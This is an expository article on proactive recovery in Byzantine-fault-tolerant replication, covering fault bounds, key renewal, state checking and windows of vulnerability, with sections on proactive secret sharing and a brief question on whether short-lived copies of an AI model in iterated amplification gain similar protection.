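# Proactive recovery: restoring replicas before compromise accumulates, and whether short-lived AI copies gain the same protection

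## Why a limit on faulty replicas fails over time

Proactive recovery keeps a replicated computer service correct over years of operation. The operators run the service on several machines, called replicas, and restore each one to trusted software and data on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. The technique comes from Byzantine fault tolerance, the branch of distributed computing concerned with components that may behave in any way, including maliciously. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) described the first general replication system to use it. The system addressed a weakness in ordinary replication: the guarantees hold only while the number of compromised machines stays below a fixed limit, and a patient attacker can exceed any such limit.

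### Replicas and Byzantine faults

A service that runs on one machine is only as reliable as that machine. Replication removes this dependence by running the service on several machines that hold the same data. Schneider (1990), in *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*, sets out the standard method. He treats a service as a set of variables and commands that change them. The commands must be deterministic, meaning that their outputs depend only on the sequence of requests, not on the time of day or the machine's speed. If all replicas start in the same state and execute the same requests in the same order, every working replica produces the same answer, and a client can compare the answers. Some programs must be rearranged to meet this requirement. For example, a controller that reads a sensor in a loop would produce different results on different replicas, because each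 would read the sensor at slightly different times. Schneider moves the reading into a client, which sends each value to the replicas as a request.

Comparing answers is easy when faulty machines stop running. A Byzantine fault is harder to handle because the faulty machine keeps running and can send contradictory messages to different recipients. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who communicate by messenger. Some may be traitors, but the loyal generals must all follow the same order.

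No procedure works when one of three generals is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant claims that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant would receive the same messages whether the traitor was the commander or the other lieutenant, so he can't tell which of them is lying. With a fourth general, the three lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and each take the majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, two true reports outweigh his false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, the lieutenants all end up with the same list of three and so make the same decision. Lamport and colleagues proved that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

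### What four replicas can prove

The same number appears when the generals become servers. Write n for the number of replicas and f for the fault bound, the largest number of faulty replicas at which the system still works correctly. Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), derive the relation between them by counting. A client stores a value and later reads it back. The service cannot wait for all n replicas, because f of them may never respond, so it must proceed once n − f replicas have stored the value. The later read also hears from only n − f replicas. The two groups have at least n − 2f members in common. But the f replicas that stayed silent may have been slow rather than faulty, in which case as many as f members of the overlap are faulty. The read can be reliable only if at least one correct replica remains:

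n − 3f ≥ 1, and therefore n ≥ 3f + 1.

For f = 1 this gives four replicas: A, B, C and D. If a write reaches A, B and C while D is slow, and a later read gets replies from B, C and D, then both B and C received the write, and at most one of them is faulty. With only three replicas, the write might reach A and B and the read might get replies from B and C. The read would then depend on B alone, which could be faulty.

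In Schneider's scheme, a majority vote needs only 2f + 1 replicas to pick out the correct output, but it assumes that the working replicas have already processed the same requests in the same order. An additional f replicas, for a total of 3f + 1, make it possible to agree on that order when a slow machine cannot be distinguished from a dead one.

Each step of Castro and Liskov's algorithm depends on a certificate, a set of matching messages from enough different replicas to prove a statement. A certificate of f + 1 messages (two in the four-replica system) must include at least one from a correct replica, so the statement is true. Clients wait for a certificate of this size before accepting a result.

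A certificate of 2f + 1 messages, or three out of four, also proves that the information will survive. Any two groups of three drawn from four replicas share at least two members, and at least one of those is correct. Any later group of three will therefore include a correct replica that has recorded whatever the earlier group recorded. The service can always assemble such a group because at least three of the four replicas are correct.

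The larger certificate also protects the order of requests. One replica, the primary, numbers each request, and the others, the backups, check the number. Suppose an attacker controls the primary, A, which tells B that number 7 is a deposit but tells C and D that it is a withdrawal. Only A and B support the deposit, one short of a certificate, while A, C and D support the withdrawal, so it can go ahead. If A had sent the withdrawal only to C, neither request would have had three supporters, and the backups would have switched to a new primary when their timers ran out. The two requests cannot both get certificates for number 7, because some correct replica would have to support both, and correct replicas support only one request per number. A further round of messages preserves the order when the primary changes.

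All of this reasoning depends on one condition: no certificate may contain more than f messages from faulty replicas.

### Safety, liveness and timing

A replicated service needs to guarantee both safety and liveness. Safety means that the service never does anything wrong, which for Castro and Liskov means that the replicas together behave like a single machine executing one operation at a time. Liveness means that clients eventually receive replies. Safety doesn't ensure this, because a service that never replies can still be safe.

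The distinction matters because the two guarantees can rest on different assumptions about time. A synchronous system has known limits on how long a message takes to arrive and on how much faster one processor runs than another. An asynchronous system has no such limits. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984) defined an intermediate case, partial synchrony, in which a limit exists but the designers do not know its value, or a known limit holds only from some unknown moment onwards.

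Letting safety depend on timing is dangerous on an open network, because an attacker can delay messages past the assumed limit, which is generally easier than taking over a machine. Castro and Liskov's basic algorithm therefore gives no wrong answers, however slow the network becomes. Only its liveness depends on timing, under the weak assumption that message delays do not keep growing faster than time passes. Some timing assumption is unavoidable. Without timing limits, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one machine may crash, as shown by earlier proofs that Dwork and colleagues take as their starting point.

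Timing also determines how much cryptography can help. In the generals' problem, where a general can tell that an expected message has not arrived, unforgeable signatures let the loyal generals tolerate any number of traitors. Dwork and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears under partial synchrony, where the system needs more than three times as many processors as faults even with signatures. Bracha and Toueg, in *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols*, found that asynchronous protocols that finish with probability 1 also need more than two-thirds of the processes to be correct. So a better protocol will not raise the one-third limit for a service on a network like the Internet.

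### One replica a year

A claim that a system tolerates f faults always applies to some period of time. Schneider defines such a system as one that meets its specification provided that no more than f components become faulty during "some interval of interest". For a flight computer, the interval might be one flight, but for the Byzantine-fault-tolerant services that preceded proactive recovery, it was the whole life of the system.

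Suppose an attacker needs a year of work to break into each machine in the four-replica service. In the first year he takes over A but makes no visible changes, and A continues to follow the protocol. Only one replica is compromised, so the service is still within its limit. In the second year he takes over B, and the service exceeds its limit of one compromised replica.

The attacker can now send a client identical false replies from A and B, and the client will accept them because two matching replies are the certificate it needs. He can also split the correct replicas. If A and B support the deposit when dealing with C and the withdrawal when dealing with D, each request has three supporters. C and D then execute different operations under the same number, each holding what looks like a valid certificate. The protocol has worked as designed throughout, but its guarantee no longer holds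 because two replicas are faulty and the proof allowed only one.

Adding replicas delays this outcome, but even a modest delay takes many of them. An attacker who compromises one replica a year exceeds the limit in year f + 1, so a service that must withstand him for ten years needs f = 10, which requires 31 replicas. That estimate assumes that every break-in takes him another year. Castro and Liskov warn that replication brings little benefit when replicas tend to fail together. If all 31 replicas share the flaw that let him into the first, he may compromise the others in an afternoon.

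### Why detection is not enough

The natural response is to find the compromised machines and repair them. This is reactive recovery: restoring a replica because someone suspects or knows that it is faulty. Schneider showed what it can achieve in principle. Let P be the number of replicas running at a given moment and F the number of those that are faulty. A majority vote gives the right output as long as

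P − F > P/2.

With five replicas and two faults, the three correct replicas are a majority, so the vote is sound. A third fault would break it. If the operators identify and remove the two faulty replicas first, the vote can absorb another fault, because two of the remaining three replicas would still be correct. If they also add repaired machines quickly enough, the service can tolerate any total number of faults over its life. But the operators must identify each faulty replica before later faults leave the correct ones without a majority, and Schneider notes that identifying them is not always possible when faults are Byzantine.

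During its first year under the attacker's control, replica A answers correctly and on time and would pass a test of its behaviour, so the operators cannot tell that it is compromised. Castro and Liskov therefore argue that recovery cannot wait for detection, because an attacker could otherwise corrupt a third of the replicas without revealing any of them.

Sousa, Bessani and colleagues add in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery* that perfect detection of Byzantine faults is unattainable in general, because what counts as malicious depends on what the application should be doing. False alarms are also a problem, since an overloaded replica can resemble a compromised one. They still consider detection useful, because worms, bots and other automated attacks often have little ability to evade monitoring, and a compromised replica that floods the network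 can do considerable harm before its scheduled recovery. They therefore use reactive recovery for detectable faults and scheduled recovery for dormant ones.

Proactive recovery restores replicas on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. Each replica returns to a known-good state, with trusted code, keys and data. Because the data change with every request, a recovering replica has to check its copy against those on the other machines. The fault bound then applies only within a window of vulnerability, which Castro and Liskov say can be a few minutes long under normal conditions. Any number of faults may occur over the life of the service, as long as no more than f replicas become faulty within any one window.

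Suppose the operators in the example restore every replica once a day. The attacker who spent a year getting into A loses it within a day, long before he has B. But he still knows how he got in, and restoring the machine doesn't fix the weakness he used. If he can repeat the break-in quickly, he may control two replicas within one window. Castro and Liskov claim protection only against attacks that take longer than the window to succeed.

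A limit on faults per window also adds an assumption about timing, as Castro and Liskov acknowledge. Safety now depends on a clock, which it did not in the basic algorithm. They consider the assumption unavoidable, because a compromised replica can discard its copy of the data, and if too many replicas lose their copies before recovery finishes, nothing would be left to recover from.

The attacker in this setting is called a mobile adversary. It moves between machines over time and controls only a limited number in any one period. The idea goes back to Ostrovsky and Yung's *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991), which lets the attacker compromise every machine in a network eventually, but only a fixed fraction in any one round.

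### Short-lived copies of an AI model

Iterated amplification, a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano for supervising AI systems, also uses frequent fresh starts. It trains a model on questions too hard for one person to answer or check, such as whether a 500-page contract is safe to sign. A person splits the question into subquestions, perhaps one for each clause, and gives each to a separate copy of the current model. Each copy is one run of the model on one task, and every run starts from the same weights (the model's learned parameters). Copies may split their subquestions further, which produces a tree, and the answers are combined up the tree until the person can answer the original question. This step is called amplification. In the next step, distillation, the developers train a new model to give in a single run the answers that the whole tree gave. The cycle then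 repeats in a larger round, using copies of the new model.

HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of this process. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of assistants, each a copy of that person who can also consult further copies. Nobody could build it, but it describes what the cycle would approach if every round of distillation were perfect. Researchers can use it to ask whether such an arrangement would give good answers before they ask whether training can reach it.

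An AI copy that starts from fixed weights, sees only its instructions and current input, and ends after one answer resembles a replica that operators restore before every request. The weights serve as the known-good state, and the window of vulnerability shrinks to one task. But Castro and Liskov's guarantee also required that the restored state be trustworthy and that no more than f replicas fail within one window. Copies of one model share the same weights and pass answers to one another, and distillation trains the next model on those answers. Do short-lived copies gain the same protection as proactively recovered replicas, and if so, against which attacks?

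## How practical Byzantine fault tolerance restores its replicas

Whether short-lived AI copies are protected in the same way as restored replicas depends on where that protection comes from, and rebooting provides only part of it. An attacker who has held a replica for a week may have changed its programs, copied the keys it uses to prove its identity, and altered its stored data. Restarting from clean software removes only the changed programs. Castro and Liskov therefore aim for recovery to ensure that the replica runs correct code, that nobody can impersonate it, and that its data are correct and up to date.

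The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether a replica is faulty when its turn for recovery comes. Usually it is healthy, so the procedure has to repair a corrupt replica without damaging a healthy one.

### What a replica keeps

Besides the service's data, each replica keeps a log of the protocol messages it has sent and accepted. To keep the log from growing indefinitely, the replicas take a checkpoint, or snapshot of the data, after every K requests and send one another its digest. A digest is a short fingerprint of the data, and the protocol assumes that nobody can find two pieces of data with the same digest. Once a replica has collected 2f + 1 matching digests for a checkpoint, it considers the checkpoint stable and discards the log entries it covers.

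A replica also limits the upper end of its log by accepting messages only for the next L request numbers after its last stable checkpoint. This prevents a faulty primary from using up the numbers by jumping to an enormous one. Castro and Liskov ran their tests with K = 128 and L = 256, so a replica whose last stable checkpoint was number 1,024 would accept messages for numbers 1,025 to 1,280.

Each pair of replicas authenticates its messages with two secret session keys, one for each direction. The sender uses the key to compute a short tag, called a message authentication code (MAC), and the receiver checks the tag with the same key. Castro and Liskov chose MACs because they are about a thousand times faster to compute than public-key signatures. But anyone with the key can produce a valid MAC, and an attacker who takes over a replica obtains all of its session keys.

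### Restarting the machine and changing the keys

Recovery starts when a hardware timer, called the watchdog, interrupts the replica and hands control to a recovery monitor, a small program in read-only memory. If the replica is the current primary, it first sends the others a message to move to a new primary, so they don't have to wait for their timers to run out. A compromised primary could send that message at any time, but this would only remove it as primary.

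The monitor then saves the log, the checkpoints and the service's data to disk, and reboots the machine. It checks the code of the operating system and the service by comparing their digest with one stored in read-only memory. If the code has changed, the monitor can fetch a correct version from the other replicas. Alternatively, the operators can keep all the code on a disk write-protected by a physical switch. The reboot removes any hostile programs, but any corruption in the saved data remains.

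The replica next discards the keys it shares with clients and sends each of the other replicas a new key for messages addressed to it. A secure co-processor, a separate chip that holds the replica's private key, signs the message that carries the new keys. Each key is encrypted so that only its intended user can read it. The replica then rejects messages with tags made with the old keys. Otherwise, an attacker who had copied those keys could pose as any client or any other replica and make the recovery fail.

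These new keys cover only incoming messages. The receivers supply the keys for outgoing messages, so for now the attacker can still forge messages from the recovering replica to the other replicas.

### Limiting the damage from a corrupt log

A compromised replica may hold log entries for request numbers that the service won't reach for months. Recovery has to discard these entries without making a healthy replica discard genuine ones. The recovering replica therefore asks the others how far the service has progressed. Each replies with the numbers of its last checkpoint and its last prepared request. A replica has prepared a request when it holds a certificate of 2f + 1 messages agreeing on that request's place in the order.

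The recovering replica then picks a reported checkpoint number, c, that meets two conditions. Besides the replica that reported c, at least 2f replicas must have reported a checkpoint no higher than c, and at least f must have prepared a request numbered c or higher. The recovering replica includes its own values in these counts.

Take the four replicas A, B, C and D, with A recovering and D compromised. A, B and C all have 1,024 as their last checkpoint and have prepared requests up to about 1,100. If D reports a checkpoint of one million, no other replica has prepared anything near that number, so A ignores the report. This prevents D from dragging out the recovery. If D reports a checkpoint of zero, no other replica has one that low, so A ignores that as well. Accepting it could have made A discard genuine entries. A settles on c = 1,024 and deletes any log entries and checkpoints numbered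 above

c + L = 1,024 + 256 = 1,280.

A now rejoins the protocol, but it sends no messages about numbers above 1,280 until it has a correct stable checkpoint at or beyond that point. If its data are corrupt, any false messages it sends as a result can concern only requests numbered up to 1,280.

Replica A also has to stop the attacker from forging messages in its name. It sends the other replicas a recovery request signed by its co-processor, and they number it as they would a client's request. Each of them issues new keys when it executes the request, which makes the attacker's copies of A's outgoing keys useless. Replicas reject a recovery request if they recently accepted one from the same machine, for example within half a watchdog period. Otherwise a compromised replica could keep the others busy with repeated requests.

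Forged messages may already have got through, but only for numbers that the other replicas were accepting when the recovery request ran. If the request has number r, the highest of these is the last multiple of K up to r, plus L. For r = 1,160 that gives 1,152 + 256 = 1,408. A waits for 2f + 1 replies to its request and takes the larger of the two limits as its recovery point:

H = max(1,280, 1,408) = 1,408.

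Recovery ends when A has a stable checkpoint at H or later. By then, any false message that A sent, or that the attacker forged in A's name, concerns requests that a correct checkpoint already covers. If clients aren't sending enough requests to reach H, the primary issues null requests, which take up sequence numbers but do nothing. The other replicas can see when A has finished, so they can measure how long recovery took.

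### Checking the data

A recovering replica must also check whether its data are correct. Copying everything from another replica at every recovery would be slow and would burden the machines still serving clients, so Castro and Liskov's state transfer finds the parts that are wrong or out of date and fetches only those.

Practical Byzantine fault tolerance restores its replicas using a tree of digests, with pages of data at the bottom level. In Castro and Liskov's experiments, each page held 4 kilobytes, each partition on the next level covered 256 pages, each partition above that covered 256 of those partitions, and the root covered all of the service's data. A page's digest depends on its position, its contents and the checkpoint at which it last changed. A partition's digest depends on the sum of the digests directly beneath it. When one page changes, the replica therefore needs to update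 only one digest on each level.

To check its data, A first gets a trustworthy root digest from f + 1 matching replies. It can then ask any single replica for the digests one level down. If that replica is faulty and sends false digests, A can detect this by computing whether they produce the root digest. A continues down the tree until it reaches individual pages. Only one replica has to send a page in full, and it doesn't need to attach a MAC, because A can check the page against the digest it already has.

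A healthy replica that has fallen behind can skip any partition whose digest is up to date. A recovering replica can't, because an attacker could have changed a page, for example by altering an account balance, and left the recorded digest as it was. The recovering replica therefore requests the digests of every partition, recomputes each page's digest from its actual contents and replaces the pages that don't match. If the replica was healthy, it does nearly all of this work on its own machine.

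The other replicas keep executing requests in the meantime and may discard the checkpoint A is working from. A then needs f + 1 matching replies about a later checkpoint. If a service changes its data faster than the network can transfer it, A could stay permanently behind. Castro and Liskov think this unlikely for most services and add that if other failures leave the service unable to proceed without A, it will wait for A to catch up.

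Castro's doctoral thesis, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2001), also suggests logging the differences the comparison finds between the corrupt and correct data, so that operators can study the attack and repair the weakness behind it.

### Why a recovering replica keeps serving

Keeping a suspect replica out of service until these checks are complete can halt the whole service. Suppose the suspect replica, A, is healthy and D is compromised. If A stops taking part, only B and C remain correct and active. They need a third member for every certificate of 2f + 1, so D can halt the service by staying silent. Recovery itself could stall, because the replicas have to agree on the order of the recovery request, and without D they need A's messages to do it.

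Wiping A's data would be worse. Suppose that A, B and D had formed the certificate for request number 7 while C was slow. If A then lost its record and D, being compromised, denied having one, only B would still report the request. A later group of A, C and D could then assign number 7 to a different request. Recovery would have made a healthy replica faulty, giving the service more faults than it can tolerate. Castro and Liskov describe this danger as recovery causing fault f + 1.

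A replica keeps its data through the reboot and processes requests while it checks that data. If it was corrupt, it may send false messages during this time, and it counts as one of the f faulty replicas until the recovery ends. A replica cannot respond while it is rebooting. Castro and Liskov stagger the recoveries so that no more than f replicas are recovering at once, and later designs add spare replicas to cover for those that are rebooting.

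### Messages that expire

New keys stop an attacker from impersonating a restored replica, but an old message can still cause harm. Suppose that on Monday the attacker controls D and has it send C a false statement. The operators restore D that night, but on Tuesday the attacker controls A and has it send C the same statement. C now holds matching messages from two replicas, which form a certificate when f = 1, even though no more than one replica was faulty at any time.

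Signatures would not prevent this, because both messages really came from the replicas named on them. While an attacker controls a machine, he can have its co-processor sign any message and store the results for later use.

The solution is to make messages expire. Every replica and client regularly issues new keys for the messages it receives, not only during a recovery. At each change, it discards the messages it has collected for unfinished certificates, except its own messages supporting a request's place in the order. It also rejects any later message tagged with an old key. As a result, all the messages in a certificate carry tags made with keys from the same period, a property Castro and Liskov call freshness. C would have discarded D's message long before A's arrived.

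Correct replicas resend any messages still needed, using the latest keys. This works only if the network can deliver a complete set of messages before the next key change. Castro and Liskov therefore make a stronger timing assumption than in their basic algorithm. Clients keep receiving replies only if, after some point, messages arrive within a constant time. They also advise keeping the interval between key changes well above three message delays, since replicas might otherwise keep discarding certificates they were about to complete.

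### Choosing a new primary without transferable proof

Expiring messages create a problem when a primary fails. The new primary must learn which requests the replicas have already agreed on, so that it does not give their sequence numbers to other requests. In Castro and Liskov's earlier algorithm, the replicas sent it their certificates, and the signatures on the messages proved that the certificates were genuine. Once messages can expire, a replica may hold a certificate that it can no longer prove is genuine.

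MACs have the same limitation even when they are new. If B receives a message from A and forwards it to C, C can't check the tag because it doesn't have the key. Castro rejects two ways around this. If B revealed the key, C still couldn't rule out that B had written the message. If A attached a second tag for C, a faulty A could make B's tag valid and C's invalid, and B couldn't tell.

The redesigned procedure relies on the replicas that sent the messages rather than the one that collected them. If a correct replica collected 2f + 1 messages, at least f + 1 of the senders were correct and can repeat what they sent. But f + 1 messages are weaker evidence than 2f + 1. For example, when the faulty primary gave number 7 to both a deposit and a withdrawal, both requests had at least f + 1 supporters, but only the withdrawal had 2f + 1.

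To tell such cases apart, each replica keeps two lists. One contains the requests that it has prepared, and the other contains every request that it has supported, whether or not enough other replicas agreed. Castro and Liskov call the term of one primary a view, and they number the views in order. When a view ends, the replicas send both lists to the next primary, which may choose a request for a given number only if it finds all of the following:

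- a replica that reports having prepared the request, in some view v;
- 2f + 1 reports that show no other request prepared under that number in view v, and nothing prepared under it in a later view;
- f + 1 reports of support for the request in view v or later.

If 2f + 1 replicas report that they prepared nothing under the number, the new primary fills it with a null request.

Suppose the withdrawal went through as number 7 in view 0, and view 1 ended before the replicas had agreed on anything. D, now compromised, reports that it prepared the deposit under number 7 in view 1, which makes its claim look more recent than the genuine record. But the new primary, C, can accept the deposit only if a second replica supported it in view 1, and none did. C waits until it has reports from A, B and itself, which agree on the withdrawal.

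These reports carry MACs, so the new primary can't prove to the others what it received. Every replica therefore gets every report and acknowledges it to the new primary, which uses a report only after receiving 2f − 1 acknowledgements from other replicas. The backups then repeat the selection from the same reports. If they reach a different result, they move to the next view, which has another primary. The redesign also removed signatures from the handling of ordinary requests. Signatures had been the main factor limiting the speed of earlier systems.

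### Deriving the window of vulnerability

The rule about fresh messages makes it possible to calculate the length of the window of vulnerability. Tk is the longest time a correct replica or client goes between key changes. Tr is the longest time from when a replica becomes faulty to when it finishes recovering.

All the messages in a certificate that a correct replica accepts originate within a period no longer than 2Tk. This limit would be Tk if replicas always checked tags themselves, but during a change of primary they may accept a message because f + 1 other replicas report that it is authentic.

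Some of the senders may have been faulty at the time. Any sender that was faulty at some point in this period must have become faulty no more than Tr before the period began, because otherwise its recovery would already have finished. So all the break-ins that could affect the certificate fall within a stretch of time of length

Tv = 2Tk + Tr.

If no more than f replicas become faulty in any stretch of this length, no certificate contains more than f messages from faulty replicas, as all the earlier reasoning about certificates requires.

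Castro and Liskov tested the protocol on a replicated file system, with new keys every 15 seconds and a watchdog interval of three and a half minutes. They put the resulting window at

2 × 15 seconds + 3.5 minutes = 4 minutes.

Here the watchdog interval is used as Tr. If an attacker compromises a replica just after it recovers, the replica stays faulty until its next recovery ends, which is one interval later if both recoveries take equally long. Castro and Liskov describe the resulting window as a minimum because a slow recovery lengthens it. A larger set of files needed a ten-minute watchdog interval, which gave a window of ten and a half minutes. When Castro and Liskov assumed a one-second reboot, they could set the interval to one minute, and the window fell to a minute and a half.

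The watchdog interval must be at least four times as long as one recovery, with some margin for busy periods, because restoring 3f + 1 replicas, at most f at a time, takes four rounds. In the test with the four-minute window, a recovery took up to 43 seconds, so four in succession could take almost three minutes of the three-and-a-half-minute interval.

The formula puts no upper limit on the window. Operators control the timers that determine the key and watchdog intervals, but an attacker can increase Tr by flooding the network to delay recoveries. Castro and Liskov propose that replicas time one another's recoveries and alert an administrator when one takes too long. The administrator could then suspend client requests and let the recovery finish over a private network. They argue that this interruption gives the attacker no new power, because anyone who can block a recovery can also block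 ordinary requests. Later researchers disputed whether a system that depends on timing in this way is safe.

### Three pieces of trusted hardware

Administrators could restore the replicas by hand, but not every few minutes. Automatic recovery requires some parts of each machine to remain trustworthy while an attacker controls the rest. Castro and Liskov assume three such parts.

The watchdog timer guarantees that recovery begins. If it were ordinary software, an attacker could switch it off and keep control of the replica indefinitely. Tr would then have no limit, and the attacker could compromise replicas one at a time, as was possible before proactive recovery. The attacker must also be unable to change the timer's rate. Some timers sold at the time let software reset them, and Castro and Liskov suggest blocking this with a physical switch on the board.

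The replica relies on its recovery monitor and the other replicas' public keys when it restarts, so it keeps both in read-only memory. An attacker who could rewrite the monitor could make every reboot load his own code. If he could replace the public keys, the restored replica would run correct code but would accept his messages as coming from B, C and D, and would fetch its data from him.

The secure co-processor protects the replica's identity by signing and decrypting with the private key without ever revealing it. If the key were stored on an ordinary disk, an attacker could copy it and announce new session keys in the replica's name after every recovery, and the other replicas could not tell the attacker's announcements from the real ones. Castro and Liskov point out that in the one earlier scheme that accounted for such theft, a replica could only alert an administrator.

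Keeping the key secret is not enough, because an attacker who controls the machine can have the co-processor sign many key announcements and save them for later. The co-processor therefore adds a counter value to everything it signs, and the counter only goes up. The restored replica's first announcement has a higher value than any saved one, and the other replicas ignore announcements with lower values than the last one they accepted.

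All three assumptions fail against an attacker who can physically reach the machine, and the operators would then have to intervene. Earlier proactive schemes relied on stronger assumptions. They kept a replica's entire program in read-only memory, and most also assumed that the connections between replicas stayed secure after a break-in. Castro and Liskov's prototype simulated the co-processor, the read-only memory and the watchdog in software, and imitated each reboot with a pause. Their experiments therefore measured the overhead of recovery but did not test whether an attacker could defeat the hardware.

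### What the proof covers

Castro gives a full formal proof of safety for a version in which replicas sign every message and never recover. For the version with MACs, he only sketches a proof that a change of primary preserves the order of requests. Castro and Liskov argue informally that recovery preserves two properties. First, when a correct replica holds a certificate, the correct replicas that contributed to it still have a record of their messages or a later stable checkpoint. Second, a correct replica's data matches the result of executing the agreed requests in order.

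Castro and Liskov consider healthy and faulty replicas separately in their argument. A healthy replica keeps its log and data during recovery, so both properties continue to hold. If the replica was faulty, the others accept no false messages from it beyond the recovery point, and it finishes recovery with a correct checkpoint at that point. The reasoning is plausible, but it has not had the same scrutiny as the formal proof. Castro and Liskov call algorithms of this kind subtle. They wrote their program to follow the formal description closely, and comparing the two exposed several errors in the code and omissions in the description.

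Even a complete proof would show only that the service gives correct answers if the cryptography and trusted hardware work as assumed and no more than f replicas become faulty in any window. Under those conditions, the answers would be correct whatever the attacker did with the replicas he controlled. The proof would not show that real attackers stay within the limit of f, and a flaw shared by all the replicas can let an attacker exceed it at once.

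Replication helps with bugs that appear only on some runs. Castro reports that one such bug occurred in a replica during his tests and that the service kept working correctly.

The guarantee also does not cover secrecy. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that a faulty replica may leak information to an attacker, because replicas need to read the data to execute requests on it. Clients can encrypt data the service does not need to read, but a single compromised replica can expose the rest, and restoring that replica does not remove the attacker's copies.

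## Renewing secrets, and participants who act only once

A restored replica can replace a stolen session key, but other secrets, such as medical records, the text of a will or the master key an authority uses to sign certificates, have to stay the same for years. Cryptographers protect such a secret by splitting it among several servers, so that no single server holds it, and changing the pieces on a schedule without changing the secret.

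### Splitting a secret among three servers

Secret sharing divides a secret into pieces, called shares, so that a fixed number of shares recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret in a polynomial. When two shares are enough to recover the secret, the polynomial is a straight line. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and each server's share is the value at x equal to that server's number. The arithmetic uses only remainders after division by a prime, here 17.

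Take the secret 5 and a randomly chosen slope of 3. The line 5 + 3x gives server 1 the share 8, server 2 the share 11 and server 3 the share 14. Two points determine a line, so any two servers can recover the secret. For servers 1 and 2, the calculation is

secret = 2 × (share 1) − (share 2) = 16 − 11 = 5.

One share reveals nothing about the secret, because for each possible secret from 0 to 16 there is a line that gives server 1 a share of 8, and all of these lines are equally likely.

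Over a long period, this scheme has the same weakness as a fixed fault bound. An attacker who steals the 8 this year and the 11 next year can compute the secret, even if the operators restored server 1 in between.

### The mobile adversary

Ostrovsky and Yung model the mobile adversary as a player with a fixed number of pebbles. He controls a server while a pebble sits on it, and he may move the pebbles after every round. When he lifts a pebble, the server reboots with clean software from read-only memory. They describe the reboot as a response to detection, but in their model the adversary decides where detection happens, so a server he never leaves is never cleaned. They also give him unlimited computing power, so encryption alone cannot protect the secret.

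Against such an attacker, a rebooted server needs fresh randomness as well as clean software, because an attacker who has read its store of random numbers can predict every random choice it will make. The server has also lost its data, which the other servers must supply again. They send only what it would hold now if it had followed the protocol throughout. If they also sent old shares, a compromised server could pretend to have rebooted and collect them.

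Ostrovsky and Yung outlined proofs that a network can keep data secret and correct under these conditions, as long as the attacker never controls more than a small constant fraction of the servers at once. They did not specify the fraction, and they left open how to make the method efficient. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) turned the idea into a more practical scheme that tolerates any minority of compromised servers in each period, but is secure only if the attacker cannot break standard cryptography.

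### Changing the shares but not the secret

Herzberg and colleagues divide time into periods, such as days or weeks, and renew every share at the start of each one. The servers add a random polynomial whose constant term is zero to the polynomial that holds the secret. In the example, they might add 4x:

(5 + 3x) + 4x = 5 + 7x.

The new shares are 12, 2 and 9, since 19 and 26 leave remainders of 2 and 9. The secret is still 5, because 4x is zero at x = 0.

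Suppose the attacker stole server 1's old share, 8, and after the renewal steals server 2's new share, 2. Combining them gives 2 × 8 − 2 = 14, which is wrong. He can't correct the error, because every possible secret is consistent with what he has. The secret could be 5, if the slope went from 3 to 7, or 6, if it went from 2 to 15. He needs two shares from the same period. For a secret that must last five years, weekly renewal cuts the time he has to collect them from five years to one week.

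No single server can be trusted to choose the 4x, so each contributes a random slope. If the three servers choose 1, 9 and 11, the slopes add up to 21, which is 4 modulo 17. Each server sends every other server only the value that the recipient has to add to its share.

### Why old shares must disappear

Renewal doesn't protect the secret if server 2 keeps a backup of its old share. An attacker who took the 8 from server 1 last week and finds the 11 on server 2 today can compute the secret, 5. Keeping the update values is just as dangerous. Server 2 added 8 (4 × 2) in the renewal, so an attacker who finds that number and the new share can subtract to get the old share. Herzberg and colleagues therefore have each server erase everything it used in the renewal except its new share.

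No classical protocol can avoid the need for servers to erase their old shares. If servers never erased anything, an attacker who visited them one by one would eventually read all their past shares, including enough from a single period to reconstruct the secret. Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, show that quantum computers could in principle remove the need for erasure, even if the servers exchange only ordinary messages. They chose the problem because erasure is hard to ensure in practice. A deleted file may survive in a backup or on the disk.

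An attacker who controls a server during a renewal learns more than that server's share. If he controls server 3, he sees it add 12 to its share and can divide by 3 to find that the slope changed by 4. He can then convert any old share into the matching new one. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count a server compromised during a renewal as compromised in the periods before and after it. In the three-server example, the attacker has then reached his limit of one server in both periods, so he has no second share to convert.

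### Catching a server that cheats

So far the attacker has only read data. If he controls server 3 during a renewal, he can also destroy the secret. Suppose server 3 distributes values of 1 + 11x instead of 11x. The new shares become 13, 3 and 10, which agree with one another but recover 6. He could also send values that do not lie on one line, so different pairs of servers would recover different secrets.

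Each server must therefore prove that its contribution has a constant term of zero without revealing the contribution. Herzberg and colleagues use a number g whose powers are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which repeat after 17 steps in this small example. Server 3 publishes g¹¹ as a commitment to its slope. Server 2 should receive 11 × 2 = 22, or 5 after division by 17, and it checks that

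g⁵ = (g¹¹)².

Both sides equal g⁵, so the check succeeds. If the hidden constant were 1, server 2 would have received 6, and the check would fail because g⁶ would not match g⁵.

A failed check doesn't show who cheated, because server 2 could be lying about what it received. Server 3 can defend itself by revealing the value and showing that it matches the encrypted message it sent earlier. The honest servers then agree on which server cheated, leave its contribution out of the renewal and ask the operators to reboot it. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel later found attacks on existing schemes of this kind and published modified versions to resist them.

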